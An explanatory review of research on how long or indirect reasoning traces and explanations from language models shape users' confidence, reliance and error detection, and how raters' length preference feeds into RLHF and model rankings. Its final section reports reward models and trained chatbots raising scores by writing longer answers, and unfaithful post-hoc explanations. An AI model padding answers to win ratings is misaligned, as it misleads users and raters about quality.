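# How Verbose or Indirect Reasoning in Language Model Responses Affects Users

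## What users see when a language model shows its reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. Many current models write out their reasoning before they give an answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. In it, the model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks it, and sometimes drops it for another. Developers train models to do this because it improves the answers, especially in mathematics, coding and analysis.

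Products can also show users the model's reasoning, or some version of it. It matters most to people who cannot check the answer themselves. A student stuck on a physics problem has to decide whether to accept the model's answer, and the reasoning beside it looks like evidence. Researchers have tested in experiments whether seeing the reasoning helps readers catch mistakes or only makes them more comfortable with the answer. The results depend a good deal on exactly what the readers saw.

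### Four displays of one answer

Suppose someone asks what 17 tickets cost at $24 each. A product could respond in any of these ways (the wording is invented):

| Display | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | $408. |
| Reasoning trace | I need 17 × 24. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. Together 398. Wait, 340 + 68 is 408. Check another way: 24 × 10 = 240, 24 × 7 = 168, and 240 + 168 = 408. Good. The answer is $408. |
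| Reasoning summary | Split 24 into 20 and 4, multiplied each by 17, added the results and checked the total. The answer is $408. |
| Post-hoc explanation | $408. At $25 each, 17 tickets would cost $425. Each one is $1 cheaper, so take off $17. |

The reasoning trace is the intermediate text, including any mistakes. A reasoning summary is a shorter version of the trace that the user sees instead, and in this example it leaves out the incorrect total of 398. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after the answer is settled. The one in the table uses correct arithmetic and is probably the easiest to follow, but it refers to $25 tickets, which do not appear in the trace.

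The summary and the explanation may come from a different model than the one that answered. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested all four displays and used three models to make them. DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and the traces, GPT-4o-mini summarised the traces, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the trace from what it calls the reasoning representation, the form in which the user sees the trace. A product can present the same ticket calculation as running text, as a plan followed by its execution, or as a series of smaller problems.

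### What the leading products display in late 2026

The largest American laboratories do not release the raw reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers that covers Claude Fable 5.2, lists no setting that returns it. By default that model returns no reasoning text, but a developer can request a summary, which a separate model writes. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra and provides a summary only on request. Google's models, including Gemini 4 Argon, return only the final output unless the developer turns on "thought summaries", according to Google's *Gemini thinking*.

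The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's V4 model returns its chain of thought in a field next to the answer, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, also emit their raw chain of thought. The models OpenAI hosts itself will not offer this for the time being, according to its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but customers who wanted the same from the Claude 4 models had to contact their account team, according to *Extended thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

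These documents all describe the programming interface, which developers use to build on a model. The companies' own chat apps and products built by others can differ. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) note in *Explaining Too Much?* that ChatGPT typically puts its reasoning in a drop-down that users can open. Many users may therefore never read it.

A summary of a model's reasoning can be longer than the answer. In OpenAI's example of the feature, a request for the capital of France produces a six-word answer and a reasoning summary of more than seventy words. The summary includes a thought about adding some of the city's charm and a decision to avoid "extra fluff".

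None of these settings controls explanations within the answer itself, which are common. In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) had three raters read GPT-4's responses to 200 instructions, which the researchers had picked as likely to benefit from an explanation. At least two raters found an explanation in 137 of the responses. With a reasoning model, such an explanation is often post-hoc in effect, even when it reads as if the model is still working out the answer. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summarised thinking reaches the answer, 21, before the visible response begins with a statement of which method it will use.

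### Length is not the same as indirectness

People who complain that a model "goes on too long" may mean either of two things. Here is the ticket problem again, first in a version that is short and direct:

> 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so 17 tickets cost $408.

The next version is long but still direct. Every sentence moves towards the answer.

> The task is to find the cost of 17 tickets at $24 each, which is 17 × 24. Since 24 is 20 plus 4, the multiplication can be split into two parts. The first is 17 × 20, or 340, and the second is 17 × 4, or 68. Adding them gives 408, so 17 tickets cost $408.

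The last is about as long, but it repeats itself and reverses:

> The total is 17 × 24. The first part is 17 × 20, or 340, and the second is 17 × 4, or 68, which gives 398. That is wrong, so I'll start again. The first part is 17 × 20, or 340. The second is 17 × 4, or 68. Adding them gives 408, so 17 tickets cost $408.

Verbosity is text beyond what the reader needs to understand, check or use the answer. What counts as verbose depends on the reader. The long, direct version wastes an accountant's time but might be right for a nine-year-old. Measuring the excess is a separate problem. Indirectness is reasoning that reaches its conclusion through repetition, detours, abandoned attempts or reversals. Someone reading the reversing version has to take in $398 and then discard it, and anyone who stops halfway leaves with the wrong price. Indirect reasoning can also be brief, as in "$398, no, $408."

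Real reasoning traces tend to be both long and indirect, because models use them to try approaches and abandon some. This makes it hard for experiments to separate the effects of length and indirectness. Fernandes and colleagues compared an answer alone, a summary and a full trace, and they treat the three as points on one scale of verbosity. But a full trace is also less direct than a summary. In their study, it came from a different model as well (gpt-oss-20b rather than GPT-5), and participants saw it before the answer, which was hidden behind a button. The researchers chose problems on which the two models performed equally well, so answer quality should not explain a difference between the groups, but readers can't assume that length alone does.

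### What a reader thinks and what a reader does

Perceived quality, which is how highly a reader rates a response whether or not it is correct, can differ from usefulness. Lim and colleagues showed 50 participants reasoning from GPT-5 in six layouts. The participants preferred layouts with an explicit plan or a breakdown into subproblems, but plain step-by-step text helped them more when they had to find an error.

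Trust is a reader's stated belief that a system or an answer is reliable, which researchers usually measure with a rating scale. Reliance is what the reader does, such as accepting the answer or changing a decision to match it. A reader in a hurry may say that chatbots are untrustworthy but still copy the answer. Overreliance is accepting an answer that is wrong.

Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. Someone who is 70% sure of each of ten judgments is well calibrated if about seven turn out to be correct. To measure calibration, researchers need a confidence rating and the correct answer for each judgment. Fernandes and colleagues had participants set a confidence slider after every problem.

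An explanation's plausibility is how convincing and coherent it seems to a human reader. Its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's answer, which can't be tested just by reading the text. Kunz and Kuhlmann, who take the distinction from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, give an example of how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Asked for 12 divided by 4, a person might answer 3 and describe a pizza of twelve slices shared among four people. The description is helpful, but the person may not have thought of pizza while working out the answer.

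### Ten answers, worked through

Suppose a reader judges ten answers from a model, five right and five wrong, without knowing in advance which are which.

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Answer is wrong | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Four figures follow from this table:

- Share of right answers accepted: 4 ÷ 5 = 80%.
- Share of wrong answers accepted: 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. This is the rate of overreliance.
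- Overall accuracy: the reader judged six answers correctly, by accepting four right ones and rejecting two wrong ones, so 6 ÷ 10 = 60%.
- False trust: of the seven answers the reader accepted, three were wrong, so 3 ÷ 7 is about 43%.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the probability that an answer is wrong given that the reader judged it correct. It is easy to confuse with overreliance because both count the wrong answers that the reader accepted. False trust is that count divided by the number of accepted answers, while overreliance is the count divided by the number of wrong answers.

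The difference matters because false trust depends on how good the model is. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers the reader accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers the reader accepts. Then

false trust = (1 − *p*) × *b* ÷ [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*].

With *p* = 0.5, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.6, this gives the 43% above. If the same reader, with the same habits, used a model that is right nine times out of ten, false trust would drop to 0.06 ÷ 0.78, or about 8%, although the reader would be no better at spotting errors. Palod and colleagues guarded against this by giving each participant eight problems, four with right answers and four with wrong ones, which makes careless acceptance visible. Their false-trust percentages therefore describe a model that fails half the time and shouldn't be applied to a product that fails less often.

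A low false trust figure can also mislead. A reader who accepts only one of the ten answers, and happens to pick a right one, has false trust of zero. But that reader has also rejected four right answers, and overall accuracy is still 60%.

Now add a trust rating. Imagine three readers who each give the model 6 out of 7 for trustworthiness, and who each accept seven of the ten answers:

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy | False trust |
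|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 80% | 29% |
| 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 43% |
| 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 20% | 71% |

Every row has the same rating and the same number of accepted answers. The readers differ in which answers they accepted, and a rating of the system as a whole does not measure this. A study that reports only that a display raised trust therefore does not show whether its readers ended up better or worse off.

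Even well-calibrated confidence may not help readers find their mistakes. If the reader in the middle row says "60% sure" about every judgment, their stated confidence matches their accuracy exactly. But they are just as sure when wrong as when right, so their confidence doesn't help them decide which answers to recheck. Fernandes and colleagues use a separate term, metacognitive sensitivity, for how well confidence distinguishes right judgments from wrong ones.

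### Older findings from explainable AI

Researchers encountered these problems before language models wrote their own justifications. The field of explainable AI developed around systems built for one narrow task. Their explanations were typically structured, such as a heat map over the parts of an image that influenced a classification, or a list of the factors that most affected a score. According to Palod and colleagues, the systems were reliable but opaque, and the explanations were meant to increase people's trust in them.

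Increasing people's trust in an AI does not necessarily improve their decisions. Palod and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the ten-answer example, suppose an explanation persuades the reader to accept one more right answer and one more wrong one. Agreement rises from seven answers to nine, accuracy stays at 60%, and false trust rises from 43% to 44%. Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and colleagues, in which displaying the system's confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not the accuracy of their decisions, because people still could not tell right outputs from wrong ones with similar scores.

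Fernandes and colleagues cite 2019 work by Eiband and colleagues, which found that "placebic" explanations could influence how much people trusted a system. These explanations have the form of a reason but give no information about the decision. For the tickets, one might read: "The price is $408 because that is the result of the calculation."

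## How explanation length affects trust and confidence

The work on placebic explanations suggests that readers respond partly to an explanation's form, whatever its content. Length is part of that form, and two experiments varied it using text from real models. In one, longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers. In the other, people agreed with the model more often when they saw its reasoning, but seeing about three times as much reasoning made no detectable difference to how often they agreed.

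### What people think a model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, recruited 301 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some participants got multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others got trivia questions answered by GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o that the paper calls simply GPT-4o. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so their error rates don't show how accurate current products are, but the findings about readers may still apply.

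The researchers compared people's confidence with the model's own. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so when it picks option A, researchers can see how much probability it gave to A. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". Users don't normally see these probabilities and have to judge from the text.

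Steyvers and colleagues define two gaps between the model's internal confidence and the confidence of people who read its explanations. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each matches the model's accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted judgments into groups by stated confidence. They compared each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right, then averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

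calibration error = Σ (*n*ₘ ÷ *N*) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of judgments in group *m*, and *N* is the total. Suppose someone makes 40 judgments. They are 90% sure on 30 of them, and the model is right on 18 of those (60%). They are 50% sure on the other 10, and the model is right on 5 of those (50%). The first group is off by 0.30 and the second by 0, so the calibration error is (30 ÷ 40) × 0.30 = 0.225.

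The AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the models' default explanations:

| Model | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: readers | AUC: model | AUC: readers |
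|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated them fairly well. This discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for every model. The calibration gap was less consistent. It was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 but only about 0.02 for the trivia questions.

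Readers mostly erred by being too confident, but the choice of questions probably exaggerates this. The researchers picked questions to cover the range of model confidence fairly evenly, which made the trivia set unusually hard. GPT-4o-mini answered 85% of a larger trivia sample correctly but only 63% of the questions in the experiment. A reader who correctly judged the model's usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident.

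### Longer explanations raised confidence

The other 179 participants took part in the second experiment, the only one to vary length. The researchers had the models write explanations at three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") and three lengths. The shortest version gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, and had a median length of 9 words. The median was 24 to 34 words for short explanations, depending on the model, and 64 to 115 for long ones.

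People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no reasons. The paper reports that the data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations affected confidence differently as if they didn't, and over 100 times as likely for the same comparison between short explanations and no reasons. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure how strong the evidence for a difference is, but not how large the difference is.

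Long explanations made people more confident but no better at judging whether answers were correct. Average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the statement of certainty, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned "I am sure" and "I am not sure" without regard to the model's actual confidence, so the wording was often misleading.

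Participants were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones when its stated certainty matched its internal confidence. When the researchers reanalyzed only those judgments, AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, however, because they rarely knew enough to improve on the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

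### In hiring decisions, extra length made no clear difference

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. For each candidate, participants saw scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and ten past hiring decisions they could use to infer what the employer wanted. They first decided alone whether to hire the candidate, then saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, initial or final.

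The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. In the first 20 rounds, the participant and the AI had the same information. In the next 20, the participant also saw a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI did not have it. Participants then had a good reason to overrule the AI, because personality fit had the largest weight in the formula that determined the correct decisions (1.5, against 1.2 for experience and 1 for education).

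| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Agreement measures reliance, though Chen and colleagues call it "trust". Once participants had the extra information, brief and extensive reasoning each raised agreement by about 4 percentage points (*p* < 0.001 for both). Agreement did not differ between the two groups in either phase.

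Participants who saw reasoning also gained less from the personality score. The researchers attribute this to people trusting the AI when they should have relied on what they knew, which is probably part of the explanation. The gain is second-phase accuracy minus first-phase accuracy, and the researchers say that seeing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first phase, when following the AI was sensible. That higher starting point would shrink the gain even if everyone finished with the same accuracy. The effect is also small in practice, since the gap of 3.2 points between no reasoning and extensive reasoning is about two-thirds of one decision in 20.

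### Why the two experiments might differ

The results conflict less than they appear to, because each experiment contains two comparisons, one between no reasons and a few, and one between a few and many.

| | Steyvers and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest version | Answer and stated certainty, 9 words | Recommendation only |
| Middle version | 24 to 34 words | About 60 words in the published example |
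| Longest version | 64 to 115 words | About 180 words in the published example |
| Lengths each participant saw | All three | One |
| Participant decided first | No | Yes |
| What the researchers recorded | Estimated probability that the answer was right | Whether the final decision matched the AI's |
| Effect of adding some reasons | More confidence | More agreement |
| Effect of adding more | More confidence | None detected |

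Both experiments found that adding some reasons had an effect. A third experiment, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), supports this finding, as explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. In that study, 28 participants wrote that they had submitted a different answer from the model's when the model gave no explanation. One commented that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete". The disagreement is about the effect of extending an explanation beyond the first few sentences.

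The two studies may have reached different results because their brief texts differed in length. The brief text in Chen and colleagues' example was about 60 words, nearly as long as PaLM 2's long explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. If each additional sentence persuades less than the one before, adding text may have had less effect in Chen and colleagues' study because the brief text was already long. The size of the length difference doesn't explain the different results. Chen and colleagues' extensive text is about three times as long as their brief one, which is similar to the ratios in the earlier experiment and a larger difference in words.

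The extra text also differed in content between the two studies. Gemini wrote the extensive hiring explanations under instructions to give three separate reasons for its decision, while the brief version kept only one. Steyvers and colleagues' long explanations often repeated themselves. In one, about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 states several times that the carts end up with the same velocity. If content were what mattered, the extra length should have helped the hiring text more. But Steyvers and colleagues' short explanations were not always just shorter versions of the long ones. For the cart question, the short, unsure explanation discusses option A and then states that the correct answer is D, a contradiction that the long version doesn't have. Some of the apparent effect of length may therefore come from differences in quality.

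The tasks also put people in different positions. Few participants could check an answer about collisions or world history, so they had little except the text to judge it by. The hiring participants could look at the ten past cases themselves, and they had already made a decision. When that decision matched the AI's, reasoning could hardly increase agreement. Adding some reasoning still changed what they did, but having decided first left less room for a second, smaller effect. The hiring measure was also coarser. Someone whose confidence in the AI rises from 65% to 75% gives a different estimate on a scale but makes the same hiring decision.

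The most important difference may be that Steyvers and colleagues' participants saw all three lengths in one session, so a 100-word explanation could follow a 9-word one and look thorough by comparison. Each participant in the hiring study saw only one kind of display and had nothing to compare it with. Many may also have skimmed, because the text appeared at 20 words a second, several times faster than most people read, and they had up to 40 texts to get through.

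No experiment has varied these features separately, so choosing among the explanations is a matter of judgment. The contrast between lengths and the different starting points seem the most likely explanations. Extensive reasoning may also have had a small effect that the hiring experiment missed. Agreement was slightly higher with extensive reasoning in both phases, by 0.7 and 0.4 points, the direction Steyvers and colleagues would predict.

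### Psychological accounts of why length persuades

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a shortcut for judging accuracy. The idea comes from research on persuasion. Both papers cite a 1984 study by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who found that the number of arguments swayed people with little at stake, while people with more at stake paid attention to the arguments' quality.

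A second account is based on people's tendency to believe statements more readily when they are easy to read. Steyvers and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Daniel Oppenheimer as support for the persuasive effect of length, but it fits their result poorly. Oppenheimer found that needlessly long words made writers seem less intelligent, apparently because the text was harder to process.

The third possibility is an illusion of understanding. People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. A long explanation of momentum might make a reader feel they understand the physics, and they might take that feeling as a sign that the answer is right.

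People had more confidence in a 100-word explanation than in a 9-word statement, even though the statement is easier to read. This is evidence against the simplest version of the ease-of-processing account. But an explanation could still make the answer itself easier to accept, and neither experiment measured how easy the text felt to read. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm an AI assistant was and whether it adapted its answers to the user's background, and found that longer or more readable answers were not more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because adapting the answers lengthened them by only 21 words on average, and both length and readability changed along with the features the study varied.

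The shortcut account explains why confidence rose in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment while readers got no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It fits the hiring experiment less well, because three reasons worked no better than one. A modified version fits both results more easily. Readers may mainly notice whether the model has given reasons, and respond to length only when they can compare it with something.

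An illusion of understanding would produce much the same pattern, and these experiments can't distinguish it from a shortcut. To tell them apart, researchers would need to ask people how well they understood an explanation and then test them on it. If longer explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding but not their test scores, and their confidence in the answer followed the ratings, that would favour the illusion.

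Some evidence suggests that longer explanations don't improve understanding. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined conversations between students and an AI tutor. Each additional 100 words in the tutor's response was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Responses that developed the point concretely were associated with more understanding, even after accounting for length. However, the researchers did not control the length of the responses, and a tutor may write more for a student who is already struggling.

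### Whether longer answers are more often right

Readers could reasonably use length to judge an answer if longer answers were usually better. Steyvers and colleagues designed their experiment so that length could not help readers in this way, by showing each question about equally often in every style. Length could be informative outside the experiment, but researchers have tested this mainly on reasoning traces. Most of their results link longer traces to worse answers, the opposite of what readers expect.

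In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), wrong responses to a set of mathematics problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. Problem difficulty could explain this gap, since hard problems lead to both longer responses and more mistakes. *ShorterBetter* (2025) controlled for difficulty by generating ten responses to each of 150 problems and comparing right and wrong responses to the same problem. The wrong ones were still more than 5,000 tokens longer on average. The models were small and trained on output from DeepSeek R1, but *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also found, across ten reasoning models, that shorter traces for the same question were more often right.

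How well the length of a model's reasoning trace predicts whether its answer is right depends on the type of question. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) found that length predicted errors about as well as asking the model how confident it was. They argue that the signal emerges when developers train a model to reason. Althoubi (2026) disputes this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, concluding from tests of eight models on five sets of questions that the format of the question matters more than the training. Using shorter output to predict correct answers gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. On one of the mathematics sets, length worked best for Gemma 3 27B, which has had no reasoning training.

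The relationship between response length and accuracy also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among fairly short answers and fell to 44.4% in the longest group. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still right 84.4% of the time in its longest group, only a few points below its peak. By contrast, *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that most models did slightly better with longer reasoning traces. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 in the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 in the longest.

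These results are of limited use to someone reading a chatbot's answer. The leading American products hide the raw trace, and a summary's length may not match the original's. Even with the full trace, the reader would need to know what counts as long for that model and that kind of question. Althoubi found that length became a worse guide for all eight models on question sets other than the one used to develop the signals.

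The length of the text that users see appears to be a weak cue to whether it is correct. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 169 radiology questions to 34 models. When the models answered directly, right responses had a median of 280 tokens and wrong ones 256, a difference the researchers call negligible. When the models first received a report of relevant evidence, the medians were 660 for right responses and 668 for wrong ones.

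A longer answer gives a model more opportunities to make mistakes. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) checked the individual facts in model-written biographies of different lengths. About 94.5% were accurate in 100-word biographies, compared with 90.5% in biographies of around 500 words. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, the longer biography contains more than eight times as many errors. Readers may find the longer biography more convincing because it is detailed, but they also have far more to check.

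### When the worse answer seems more trustworthy

Detail can also affect which of two answers people trust. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested this with retrieval-based answers, which a model writes after a search for relevant documents. For each of 30 questions, they prepared a better answer, based on relevant passages that covered the topic well, and a worse one. The worse answer either drew on passages about a single aspect or came from the model's memory, with no sources.

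Participants judged the better answer more trustworthy in only 84 of 300 comparisons. In written comments, they often justified choosing the worse answer by calling it clearer or more practical. Specific examples often made an answer seem more trustworthy, whether or not they were accurate. Broader coverage didn't always help, and one participant who wanted meat dishes found an answer's broader view unhelpful.

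The participants then saw the same pairs again with an added explanation, such as a list of supporting passages or a note that an answer had no traceable source. The better answer now won 165 of the 300 comparisons, a large improvement. But these notes came close to telling people which answer was worse, and the better answer still didn't win the other 135.

The results come from only 21 crowd workers, six of whom supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Łajewska and Balog also defined quality by sources and coverage, but an answer without sources can still be correct, so participants who preferred a clear answer from the model's memory were not necessarily fooled. The study did not vary length separately from clarity and detail. Participants' comments suggest that people may like longer answers for their specific details, which an experiment that measures only word count would miss.

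## Why longer answers win in ratings and training

Developers collect ratings and train models to score well on them, so raters' shared preference for longer, more detailed answers can shape every answer a model gives, including answers to people who never rated anything. The ratings cover the answer a user sees, including any explanation in it, but not the hidden reasoning trace.

### From comparisons to longer answers

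In the standard method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a score. The usual formula turns two scores, *r*₁ and *r*₂, into the probability that a rater picks the first answer:

P(first wins) = exp(*r*₁) ÷ [exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)]

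The developer fits a reward model to the raters' choices. If it gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, raters should prefer the first 73% of the time. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If longer answers tend to score higher, writing more is an easy way to raise the reward.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement came from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B, a small model that is now long out of date, on three sets of comparisons between answers. On WebGPT, in which people had compared answers to open-ended questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain remained. On the other two sets, 27% remained for general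 conversations and 53% for technical questions.

Raters in the WebGPT data preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the scores of the reward model trained on this data had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model learned little from most pairs, and that its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer.

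The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored an answer only by how close it came to a target length. On WebGPT, this model beat the original in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary training. The judges were models simulating human raters and may have favoured length themselves, but they did not judge by length alone. The longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, although it was longer on average than the length-trained model's answers. The researchers suspect that training for length, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, also taught the model to be more descriptive.

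Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop in October 2026 for *RSI Arena*, on a larger scale and with newer models and real human votes. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same NVIDIA base model. Website visitors asked questions and compared anonymous answers. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. Nobody told the agents that length mattered, but the longer answer had won 72% of the decisive votes.

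The chatbot that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained came last in the first round, with a median answer of 61 tokens. After the second round of training, the median was 508 and the chatbot had improved more than any other. In ratings adjusted for length and formatting, NVIDIA's own chatbot would have been expected to win about 77% of the votes against it before the second round of training and 55% after. The adjustment should remove most of the direct advantage of length, so the longer answers were probably better as well. Many of its first-round answers were only a sentence or two. Five of the ten chatbots gave longer answers in the second round, but one improved by 98 rating points with almost no change in length.

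### How strongly people favour length

The 72% figure overstates the effect of length itself, because longer answers also had more lists and bold text, and the better chatbots tended to write more. But the rate rose from 57% when the two answers were of similar length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other, which suggests that length plays a part.

Compar:IA, a French government website, provides a much larger set of votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 of them and estimated the effect of length after accounting for formatting, vocabulary, sentence structure and which model wrote the answer. An increase of one standard deviation in the length difference was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 52%. Among shorter answers, the odds were 44.6% higher, enough to raise a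 50% chance to 59%. Among longer ones, they were only 6.3% higher. People seem to dislike an answer that is too short much more than they value extra length in one that is already long.

### How a length-controlled win rate works

Because collecting human votes is slow and expensive, developers often use a language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test, a model and a fixed baseline answer the same 805 requests, and GPT-4 Turbo compares their answers. The model's win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers the model's answer to the baseline's.

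Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the win rate would be if both sets of answers had the same length. They fit a formula to the judge's preferences:

P(win) = logistic[model + *φ* × tanh(*d* ÷ *s*) + request]

The model term measures the model's quality relative to the baseline, and the request term accounts for some requests being harder than others. In the middle term, *d* is the difference in length, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and *φ* is how strongly the judge responds to length. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length counts for less. The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the total into a probability.

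Suppose the fit gives a model term of 0.1 and *φ* = 0.8, and leave out the request term. The predictions are then:

| The model's answer is | Total | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation longer | 0.1 + 0.61 = 0.71 | 67% |
| The same length | 0.1 | 52% |
| One standard deviation shorter | 0.1 − 0.61 = −0.51 | 38% |

If the model's answer is longer on 80% of requests and shorter on the other 20%, its ordinary win rate is 0.8 × 67% + 0.2 × 38%, or about 61%. Setting the length term to zero for every request gives the length-controlled rate, 52%. The fit can estimate *φ* because a model's answers are longer than the baseline's on some requests and shorter on others.

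Adjusting for length made the test harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3%, and when they asked it to be concise, the rate was 22.9%. With length controlled, the figures were 51.6% and 41.9%. The adjustment also brought the ranking of models closer to the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. Those voters like long answers too, so the improvement suggests that the GPT-4 judge had been giving length more weight than people do.

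Chatbot Arena's operators later made a similar adjustment to the human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that controlling for length and formatting changed the ranking. An adjusted ranking is not necessarily fairer, because a model that writes more to cover what the user needs loses credit it deserves. In the French data, adjusting for length, formatting and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places but did not bring the ranking closer to tests of ability. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the ranking's correlation with the index fell from 0.72 to 0.64.

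### Where model judges differ from people

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents a dataset of 1.3 million human preferences between answers to questions that take several sentences to answer, and compares model judges with people on a test sample. GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice 419 times, and in 248 of those cases (59%) it chose the longer answer when people had preferred the shorter one. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same in 248 of its 432 disagreements (57%), while Llama 4 Scout was closer to even, at 232 of 431 (54%).

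These counts are weaker evidence than they look. If people chose the shorter answer more than half the time in this sample, a judge that made mistakes at random would produce the same imbalance. About 70% of the sample also comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where "preferred" means a later reply got more upvotes than an earlier one. Those voters may not have compared the two replies.

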